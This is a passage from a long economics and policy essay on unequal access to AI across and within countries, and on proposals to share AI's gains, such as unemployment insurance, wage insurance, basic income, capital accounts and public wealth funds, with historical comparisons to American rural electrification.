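The South trails the North most in internet access. Among people who are online, basic digital skills are almost as common in the South as in the North. If the South had the North's levels of electricity, internet access and skills, and 32 percent of people with the skills still used AI, about 22 percent of its people would use AI instead of 15 percent. That would close more than half of the gap in AI use with the North. The estimate is probably optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer than those already online and may have less use for a chatbot.

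An AI subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is 0.4 percent of a $60,000 income but 24 percent of a $1,000 income. Free versions and cheaper plans widen access, but they usually limit how much people can use the best models.

### Is the gap between countries widening?

Microsoft says the gap between North and South is widening. The table also includes the company's second-quarter figures, as reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

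| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Microsoft says that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North in the first quarter, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to where each group started, use grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South, and in the second quarter it grew slightly faster in the South. When a technology starts in rich countries, the gap in points usually widens in the early years even if everyone eventually gets it, so we can't yet tell from these figures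 whether the South will catch up.

The levels of use are also uncertain. Microsoft estimates them from anonymized data on its own software, adjusted for the devices people have and how many people are online. It estimated that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in early 2026, which ranked the country 21st in the world. Harvard's survey in August found about twice that share. If Microsoft's method undercounts Americans by that much, its error could be larger or smaller in countries where most people go online by phone.

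Differences in how much people use AI appear much larger than differences in how many use it. Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use in 2025 with its share of the working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, Canada 2.9 times, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Claude is only one product and is especially popular with programmers, so use of all AI may be less unequal. But the pattern resembles Comin and Mestieri's finding that technologies now reach poor countries quickly and then get much less use there.

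Heavier AI use in rich countries doesn't prove that AI will widen the income gap. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had warned of deepening inequality, but *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the company's research doesn't really support the headline.

### Who uses AI within a country

AI use is also unequal within countries. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of Americans with a bachelor's degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. Gibson (2026), in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that the rate of AI use among large firms is over double the rate for all firms, and that age groups differ even more.

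AI seems to help a far smaller share of workers in poor countries than in rich ones. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used samples of a million conversations with Claude. They matched each conversation to an occupation, estimated the value of the time saved, and ranked the occupations by pay in each country. Their index is 0 if the value is spread in proportion to employment and approaches 1 if it all goes to the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. As a rough guide, a standard index of this kind would be 0.5 if the value were spread evenly over the better-paid half of the workforce, and 0.95 if it were spread evenly over the best-paid twentieth.

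The index infers people's occupations from their tasks, which could make use look more concentrated than it is. Bick and colleagues found the same weakness in similar data. The index also covers only Claude's consumer website and excludes China because Anthropic doesn't operate there.

The concentration index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. Fan and Nguyen value all the time saved at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP in the countries they could measure, though other assumptions give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. These figures are what it would have cost to pay people for those hours, not extra income, and Fan and Nguyen leave open whether workers or firms keep the benefit.

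### Cheap phones and expensive memory

For many people in poor countries, a cheap phone is their only computer, and AI is making cheap phones scarcer because data centres need the same kinds of memory chips. Long-term contracts and firm AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese news report on a December forecast by the market research firm IDC.

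The table combines that report with GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Phones shipped worldwide | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 533 million | 180 million |
| $200 and over | 734 million | 773 million |
| All phones | 1,267 million | 953 million |

All of the decline is in cheap phones, while sales of more expensive ones rise slightly. Some of the decline will be due to phones moving into a higher price bracket, since a $180 phone costs $216 after a 20 percent increase. But a buyer who has only $180 can no longer afford that phone.

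The average price of a phone is set to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and by another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. This is an increase of about 50 percent in two years, but any given phone will rise by less, because the average also goes up when cheap models disappear. Phone makers are expected to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Android buyers will be the most affected, as Android shipments are set to fall by 15.8 percent in 2027, compared with 2.8 percent for iPhones. India and China are among the affected markets (Baburajan, 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*).

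IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that shipments had already fallen by a record 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The drop in sales doesn't mean that as many people lost access, because people can keep an old phone or buy a used one. The shortage does more harm to people who have never owned a smartphone, so the AI boom is hurting some people who have never used AI. IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028.

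### Language and skill

Japan shows how much language can matter where people already have phones and internet connections. On a common test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 percent in English and about 50 percent in Japanese in 2023. The gap fell to 9 points with GPT-4o in 2024, and on a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of working-age people in Japan using AI then rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft thinks the models' better Japanese was one cause, along with new national policies, but nobody has separated the effects of the two.

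Speakers of languages with less written material have benefited less. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos even after allowing for income and internet access. Fan and Nguyen find that concentration is more likely to fall where English is an official language. They suspect that such countries' laws, textbooks and official documents are better represented in the text that AI companies train on. But English is also an official language in Uganda, where almost all the measured gains still go to a small group of professionals.

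The World Bank recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific AI to local languages and needs rather than build frontier models. Its *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* calls this "small AI". For example, a farming assistant that answers by voice in Chichewa might be more useful in Malawi than a model that can prove theorems.

Anthropic's data from February 2026 suggest that people get better results the longer they have used Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. If practice explains this, early users gain a lead that cheaper access for others won't immediately remove. But the people who keep using Claude may be the ones it suited from the start.

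### Falling prices and open-weight models

Older AI capabilities quickly become cheap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using AI about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so processing a million words at the later price cost roughly ten cents. The newest models cost far more, partly because they generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

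Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also push prices down. Many companies can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. A university can adapt the model to a local language. The developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, which matters to a government worried that a foreign company or its regulators might cut off service.

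But running a large model takes a lot of memory, at least roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes. Compressing it to half a byte each still leaves 35 gigabytes, while a cheap phone may have 4. A compressed model with 3 billion parameters needs only 1.5 gigabytes and can run offline, but it is much less capable. Most people therefore use large open models through somebody else's data centre. The high price of memory also makes them harder to run at home.

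The best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones that the public can use. In December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the lag at about three months for the leading Chinese open model and six for the leading American one in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the most advanced models is longer.

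### When a company withholds its best model

The conflict between caution and access is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Two recent computer science graduates had published a replica by the time OpenAI released that version in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

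In addition to the government-imposed delays that *Fortune* reported, Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The case for waiting is that a powerful model benefits its user but may harm other people. A small hospital with outdated software gains little from a slightly better chatbot and could lose a great deal if criminals use the same model to break into its network.

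A company that withholds its best model from the public can still use it for its own products and research, or offer it to selected partners, while everyone else has to use the previous one. This is the concentration of power that Narayanan warns about. Withholding the model could also keep gains from reaching customers, because a firm whose rivals can't get the same model has little reason to lower its prices.

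OpenAI says some systems may need to be controlled, but taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". Gardels quotes this principle approvingly in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. It seems right for someone who needs a letter explained or a lesson planned, since an older model can do that, but it is less convincing for a business whose competitors use the newest ones.

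The time it takes for a comparable open-weight model to appear limits both the harm and the safety benefit of withholding a model. If one appears after three months, ordinary users and people preparing defences have both lost three months of access. Extending the delay would require restricting open models too, which would remove the cheapest source of capable AI.

### How electricity reached American farms

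In the mid-1930s, around nine in ten American city homes had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. Private utilities had little reason to build in the countryside. A mile of line could cost up to $2,000 and might serve only three farms, whereas a mile of town street had dozens of houses. Utilities often asked farmers to pay for the line. Those who connected faced high rates and used little power, which confirmed the utilities' belief that farmers were poor customers.

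President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Most of the demand for loans came from farmers' cooperatives, although the REA had first expected private utilities to borrow. Farmers typically paid $5 each to join a cooperative and signed up their neighbours until there were enough customers for a line. The REA then lent the cooperative the money to build it, at about 3 percent interest for up to 25 years, and helped with the engineering. The cooperative bought electricity wholesale, and its members repaid the loan through their bills. Simpler designs and standard methods cut the cost of a line to less than $1,000 a mile.

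This worked because cheaper construction and better credit both cut each farm's monthly payment. Suppose three farms share a mile of line that costs $2,000, and repay it over ten years at 6 percent interest. Each owes about $7.50 a month before using any electricity. If the line costs $1,000, the payment falls to about $3.80. If they can also repay over 25 years at 3 percent, it falls to $1.60.

About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, nearly four fifths by 1950 and more than nine tenths by the mid-1950s, although the war slowed construction. Some private utilities responded to the cooperatives by running "spite lines" to the most profitable farms in an area, which made the rest harder to serve. The REA recognized that a connection was of little use to a family with nothing to plug in, so it also lent money for wiring and appliances and sent a travelling show around the country to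 demonstrate electric stoves and farm equipment.

Rural electrification at first helped farms more than the rest of the rural economy. *Flip the Switch* (2015), by Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, compared changes in counties that received different amounts of REA lending in the 1930s. It found that the loans raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent falls in land values, but had much smaller effects outside farming. In a 2020 study of American rural electrification, Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini also found little early effect on non-farm businesses, but they found that counties connected early grew faster for decades and that the benefits exceeded the costs even in thinly populated areas.

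Landowners gained from higher land values. About two in five American farmers were tenants in 1935, and a tenant whose farm became more productive could face a higher rent. The cooperatives gave their members a share in the electricity business but not in the land.

A more recent experiment found much less benefit. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered rural Kenyan households grid connections at randomly chosen prices. Newly connected households used very little power, and over the following years the researchers found no meaningful effect on their economic situation, health or education. These households were poor, had few appliances and often suffered power cuts. American farmers in the 1930s, by contrast, could borrow to buy a water pump or milking machine and sell what it helped them produce.

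Loans like the REA's would suit the internet lines and power supplies that people need before they can use AI. In rural areas, these have the same high cost per customer that the REA's electric lines had, and private companies leave the same kinds of places unserved. Chatbots are different because each additional user costs the company relatively little, and companies already give basic versions away. Paying for everyone's AI subscription would not help a village without a connection.

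### Public programmes and the "Right to AI"

Current proposals mostly address the upper layers: the models themselves, computing power and training. The table summarizes what five of them offer.

| Programme | What it provides | Who pays | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Right to AI" | Free or cheap basic access for everyone | Governments, perhaps with companies | Research grants |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Computing, data and models for American researchers | Federal agencies and donor companies | Pilot since 2024 |
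| CalCompute | Public computing cluster in California | The state, once it provides funds | Planning |
| Apertus | Open-weight model from Swiss public institutions | Swiss public funds | Released in 2025 |
| AI Leap | AI tools and training for Estonian schools | Government and private partners | Began in 2025 |

OpenAI proposed a "Right to AI" in April 2026, in the same paper as its public wealth fund. The proposal compares access to AI with literacy, electricity and the internet, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. In August, OpenAI announced $1 million in grants, and up to $1 million in credits for its own models, for 14 projects in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In the two projects on the Right to AI, a European think tank will draft a framework for the right, and a Brazilian mathematics institute will study what researchers need, besides access, to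 turn AI into scientific progress. Results are due in 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the policy would raise incomes.

Critics see the proposal as a way to enlarge OpenAI's market. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that the proposal moves straight from schools and libraries without AI to a request for subsidies and lighter regulation for energy infrastructure. He adds that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have created CalCompute. The lobbying is weaker evidence than it sounds, because SB 1047 was mainly a safety bill and OpenAI could have opposed it for other reasons, as Salvaggio acknowledges.

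A subsidy's design would better show whose interests it serves. A voucher that people could spend on any company's model, or on a local service built on an open-weight one, would encourage competition. A bulk contract with a single company would mostly guarantee that company's sales. REA loans, by contrast, paid for lines that the customers owned. Microsoft's figures on the AI gap, which are the best known, call for the same caution because the company sells AI and cloud computing to those who would close the gap.

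The NAIRR pilot helps researchers who can't afford the computing power that AI companies have. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024, and it had supported more than 400 research teams by mid-2025. Donors include Nvidia and Microsoft, so some of the help comes as credits for their own products. The pilot could spread gains indirectly if university researchers develop things that companies would not, but the number of teams supported doesn't show whether that has happened.

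CalCompute has moved more slowly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 calls for a group of experts to plan the cluster and report by January 2027, if the state provides the money. The cluster could serve startups as well as researchers, which might help new firms compete with large ones.

A public model gives a country AI that no company can withdraw. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and published the training data and methods along with the model. It was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. A public body would have to keep spending to stay close to the frontier, but it can adapt someone else's open-weight model for far less.

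Training has the most direct evidence, though that evidence is mainly about learning. Estonia's AI Leap began with about 20,000 secondary school students. In Nigeria, a World Bank experiment reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* gave students six weeks of after-school English lessons with an AI tutor. They did better than other students by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to around the 62nd percentile. Teachers guided the sessions in school computer rooms, so the result doesn't show that students would learn as much from a chatbot alone.

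The clearest test of whether access to AI raises income comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a 2023 working paper, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide. After five months, the adviser had not changed average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 20 percent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 10 percent worse. Both kinds of owner asked it for advice, but the struggling ones asked about much harder problems. Newer models may give better advice, though they can't supply the money or customers that a struggling business lacks.

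## Which policies would share AI's income and ownership?

Governments can share the gains from AI by keeping people in work, replacing lost income or giving people part of the profits. Unemployment insurance is the quickest and best-tested tool, since most rich countries already run it and it pays people who have lost their jobs. A large public stake in AI companies could raise as much money, but lawmakers would probably have to take the shares over the owners' objections. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government would pay each American about $6 a year.

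### The plans from Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework for the United States whose responses depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main response | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with faster job turnover | Capital accounts for every American | Wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier licensing |
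| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance | Payments to people whose benefits have run out, help for hard-hit industries |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support | Possible new taxes, basic income and a public wealth fund |

A capital account is an individual's investment account, started with money or shares from the government or donors. A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. Basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the highest level of unemployment.

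The unemployment rate is a familiar trigger, but it can leave out much of the damage. In a labour force of 170 million, 5 percent unemployment means 8.5 million people are out of work. If another 10 million lost their jobs and all looked for new ones, the rate would rise to 10.9 percent. If 26 percent of those 10 million stopped looking, as on Levy Yeyati's faster path, it would rise only to 9.5 percent, just short of Anthropic's second level. The rate also leaves out underemployment, such as a computer science graduate working in a shop. Anthropic recommends also watching pay, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

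OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) covers many of the same policies. As The Decoder reports, it proposes higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on companies' sustained profits from AI and on automated labour. Cash assistance and training vouchers would start automatically when warning indicators crossed a threshold and end when conditions stabilized. OpenAI describes the ideas in the paper as "intentionally early and exploratory".

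Both companies have a financial interest in which policies governments choose. OpenAI admits that the gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Salvaggio points out that OpenAI published its paper while facing stronger competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but ordinary taxpayers would fund most of the first two levels of its proposals, including tax credits for businesses that adopt AI, which are Anthropic's customers. Taxes on AI companies appear only as possibilities at the third level. The main exception is Anthropic's suggestion that shares in AI companies could help fund the capital accounts.

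### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. An American scheme for people aged 50 or over who had lost work to imports paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The government recovered the cost through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

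Results elsewhere were weaker. In the 1990s, a Canadian experiment offered randomly chosen displaced workers a supplement to make up three quarters of any drop in pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within about six months. A few more people took full-time jobs at first, but the effect faded, and the offer did little to reduce spending on unemployment benefits. Germany introduced a scheme for older workers in 2003, but few people used it, and evaluators found no clear effect on employment.

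Age can't explain the difference, because the German scheme also covered people over 50. The Canadian experiment chose people at random, which makes its result hard to dismiss. The American estimate strictly applies only to people close to the age limit. A government could reasonably try wage insurance, but it shouldn't count on getting its money back.

The cost depends heavily on the size of the pay cut. Suppose a bookkeeper at the invented firm earned $40,000, would receive half of that in unemployment benefits (about $385 a week), and would pay a fifth of any new wage in tax.

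| Pay in the new job | Top-up over two years | Government's gain from each week back in work | Weeks sooner needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36,000 | $4,000 | $523 | 8 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 20 |

These averages cover everyone who receives the top-up, including people who would have taken the new job anyway. Wage insurance therefore pays for itself most easily when pay cuts are small, but AI that made a skill nearly worthless would cause large pay cuts.

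In the American results, people who qualified for the top-up earned more over several years, which is evidence against some economists' worry that it tempts people to accept a poor job instead of waiting for a better one. A more serious limitation is that the top-up does nothing for people who never got a first job, and American payroll data suggest that young applicants have lost the most to AI so far.

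### Paying firms to keep or train workers

A retention credit cuts a company's taxes if it keeps workers. Anthropic would limit it to firms that move people into substantially different roles as they adopt AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also wants wage-linked incentives for firms that keep and train staff.

Governments can easily pay for jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's new program leaves five people without work, and the firm retrains them all as tax advisers and receives a credit of $10,000 a year for each. If it would have created three of those jobs without the credit, the government spends $50,000 a year for two extra jobs, or $25,000 each. Unemployment benefits for those two people would cost $20,000 each for a full year, and less if they found other work.

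Evidence from Italy suggests that such subsidies work best in a temporary slump. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied payments that let Italian firms cut hours instead of staff during the financial crisis. The payments saved jobs at first, but workers gained little in the long run, and some stayed at unproductive firms when they might have moved to better ones. An American retention credit during the pandemic attracted widespread fraud.

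Amodei would "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of such policies, and expects productivity gains to offset them. Accepting those costs is easier to defend for a few years than permanently. Anthropic warns that some of its early measures could do harm if demand for human work fell permanently, because they would tie income more closely to employment. It expects to phase some of them out in that case.

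The evidence for training is stronger when employers help design it. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2020), Lawrence Katz and colleagues examined randomized trials of courses that prepared low-wage workers for jobs in particular industries. Earnings rose by more than a tenth, largely because participants moved into better-paid work. The programmes selected applicants for skills and motivation, so the results wouldn't apply to everyone. One of the most successful, Per Scholas in New York, prepared people for IT support jobs, which AI may now threaten.

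The government could remove some obstacles to finding new work at little cost. About 24 percent of American workers hold a professional licence or certificate, and Anthropic proposes that the government pay states to recognize one another's licences and shorten the path to qualification. A displaced bookkeeper who retrained as a nurse could then move more easily to where hospitals were hiring. Existing licence holders would face more competition, so some of newcomers' gains would come at their expense.

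OpenAI also proposes trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. Someone earning $40,000 a year for a 40-hour week would keep the same salary, but their hourly pay would rise by 25 percent. In a 2022 British trial of shorter working weeks, 56 of the 61 companies decided to continue afterwards. But the companies had volunteered and there was no comparison group, so the trial can't show how shorter hours would work in firms that compete closely on cost. The trial also did nothing for people without jobs.

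### Bargaining power

The Economic Policy Institute blames slow wage growth on policy rather than technology, and argues that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position. Stronger bargaining rights would cost the government little directly, since owners and customers would pay for the higher wages. Economists usually estimate that American union members earn roughly 10 to 15 percent more than similar nonunion workers.

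Partial automation can even give the remaining workers more bargaining power. Before the bookkeeping firm bought its program, each of its ten bookkeepers brought in $60,000 a year. Now five bring in the same total, so one person's absence costs the firm $120,000 a year. That gives the five a better case for a raise, unless the owner can easily replace them with the five who were dismissed. They would lose this bargaining power if a later program did the whole job, because a strike would then cost the owner nothing.

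After a 148-day strike by Hollywood's writers in 2023, studios agreed not to require writers to use AI and not to reduce their pay by treating AI-generated text as source material. Such a contract can protect the pay of writers who have work, but it doesn't create more jobs. The number of television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, mainly because studios made fewer shows.

OpenAI wants employees to have a formal say in where their companies use AI, but this may not raise their pay much. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, studied German companies before and after a change in the law on worker directors. Companies with worker directors paid about the same wages as others. They also invested at least as much, which counters the fear that worker representation drives away capital.

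Employers object that higher wages encourage them to automate. That is a real risk where a machine is already almost as cheap as a worker. But if employers have been using their power to hold wages down, they can pay more and still profit from each job. The institute's argument depends on this second case being common, and the case becomes less common as AI gets cheaper.

### Unemployment insurance

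In most American states, unemployment insurance pays people part of their former wage for up to 26 weeks while they look for work. A federal programme created in 1970 extends the payments when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic says these extensions can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. Anthropic would make extensions automatic and apply the same rule in every state.

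The studies that Anthropic cites found that extending unemployment benefits during the financial crisis and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, which is the usual objection to longer benefits. Jobs were scarce in both periods, so looking harder would not have helped many people. Benefits might discourage work more when employers are hiring, which is a good reason to make their length depend on unemployment. The studies also found that the extensions helped families keep up essential spending. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, found that household spending fell by 12 percent when benefits ran out.

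With 10 percent unemployment, 17 million Americans would be out of work. Paying each of them $20,000 a year would cost $340 billion, or a little over 1 percent of GDP. The actual cost would be lower because many would not qualify for unemployment benefits. New graduates have no earnings record, and freelancers usually aren't covered. Anthropic therefore proposes separate monthly payments for people who have exhausted their benefits and for newcomers who have looked for work without finding it.

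Even a well-funded scheme can fail to deliver the money on time. During the pandemic, some states' old computer systems could not handle the number of claims, took months to implement emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic recommends replacing these systems before a crisis, which would be useful however fast AI develops.

If people stayed out of work for years, benefits based on their former wages would become harder to justify. A dismissed lawyer would receive more than a dismissed clerk, even though neither could expect to return to their old job. Anthropic would gradually move everyone to the same minimum payment, so long-term unemployment insurance would resemble a basic income for people without work.

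### Basic income and Alaska's dividend

Basic income would also reach graduates, freelancers and carers, but it costs far more because it pays people who have jobs too. Giving $1,000 a month to 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or roughly an eighth of GDP, although richer people would return some of it through taxes.

Trials have mostly tested whether people work less when they receive the money.

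| Trial | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Two US states, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for three years | About 2 percentage points fewer people in the labour force, and 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people | About six more days of work over a year |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22.50 a month, for up to 12 years | No overall fall, but a shift from wage work to self-employment |

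The American figures come from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024), which reports the first results of a trial that Altman helped to fund. The 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month earned about $1,500 a year less from other sources than a comparison group who received $50 a month, so most of the $12,000 a year was a net gain. If AI had already removed many jobs, a small fall in people's willingness to work would matter less than it does today.

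None of these trials tested how to pay for a basic income. Donors or existing budgets provided the money, so participants didn't face the taxes that a national programme would need. The Finnish result is also hard to interpret, because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people during the trial.

Alaska provides a longer test on a whole population. Since 1982 its Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with similar states. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that dividend spending may have created enough jobs to offset any tendency to work less. The dividend is too small to live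 on, so the result doesn't show what people would do with a full basic income.

The dividend is also unreliable. Each Alaskan received $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The 2022 amount included a one-off payment for energy costs, and politics explains much of the remaining difference. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that legislators must approve the money every year, so the dividend now competes for funding with schools and other public services.

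Amodei suggests paying for basic income through taxes on AI companies or capital gains, and expects fast growth to provide the tax base. But tax revenue would grow more slowly than output if labour's share of income fell, because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose they take 30 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output rises by 32 percent and labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Tax revenue would then rise by only 20 percent, from $24 to $28.70 for every $100 of output without AI. In today's American economy, the increase would be about $1.5 trillion a year, well short of the $4.1 trillion needed to pay everyone $1,000 a month.

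### Capital accounts

Capital accounts would let people earn from AI's growth as investors. The United States already has a version for children, called Trump accounts, in which the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend the accounts to young adults starting work and to workers in exposed occupations, then to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving to a new job. AI companies could contribute some of their shares.

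Small deposits grow too slowly to protect anyone soon. At 5 percent a year above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years, $2,410 after 18 and $7,040 after 40. For every American worker to have $20,000 in five years, the government would have to deposit about $15,700 for each of them, or $2.7 trillion in all. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts cannot cushion job losses in the near future and proposes starting them early for that reason. But a government can't spend the money it deposits now on people who have already lost their jobs.

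Britain's experience suggests that people don't always claim accounts set up for them. The government put at least £250 into a Child Trust Fund for most children born between September 2002 and January 2011. By 2024, more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed theirs, which held an average of about £2,200. An American scheme could leave less money unclaimed by paying it out automatically, but its administrators would need to know where people lived and banked.

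People who lost their jobs in a recession would also have to sell shares from their accounts when prices were low, while those who kept their jobs could wait for a recovery. Accounts holding mainly AI shares would carry more of this risk than accounts spread across the whole market. But they would do well if AI companies grew rich by displacing workers, which is the situation the accounts are meant to address.

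### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund spreads that risk among everyone and can pay a dividend without waiting for individual accounts to grow. OpenAI proposes one that would invest in AI companies and the many other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Its paper leaves governments and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from.

Gardels reports that Altman has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain valuation at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a fund kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after 27. This gradual transfer would give companies and investors time to adjust, but people who lost their jobs in the first few years would receive little.

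OpenAI's reported offer to the government is much smaller. A 5 percent stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). That is $125 for each American, or $6.26 a year if the fund paid out 5 percent of its value annually. The goal is for other AI companies to offer similar stakes, but even stakes in ten companies as valuable as OpenAI would pay each person only $63 a year.

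Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the usual model. It holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The money came from oil. Norway taxes the industry very heavily and owns much of it. The US government runs a deficit, so economists warn that it would have to borrow to buy shares. It could avoid that borrowing if companies donated shares or paid taxes in shares.

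Government stakes in AI companies create another problem, because the government would own part of the companies it regulates. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict an OpenAI model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warns in The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* that officials might focus on making the investment pay off instead of protecting the public. Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a fund partly to protect themselves from regulation and Chinese competition.

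Norway largely avoids this conflict because its fund invests only abroad. The United States could not do the same, since most leading AI companies are American. It could instead hold non-voting shares through an independent manager, which would stop officials from running the companies but would not remove the temptation to protect their value. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes by arguing that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of shared ownership. That argument is more persuasive if the public gets a real say in how the companies behave, but a 5 percent stake would give the public very little say.

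### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a far larger stake. His bill would use a one-time tax to give a public fund half the shares in every company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. The bill's definition of AI covers data centres, chips and advanced robotics as well as the largest models. Companies that also run other businesses, such as online shops, would have to split them off.

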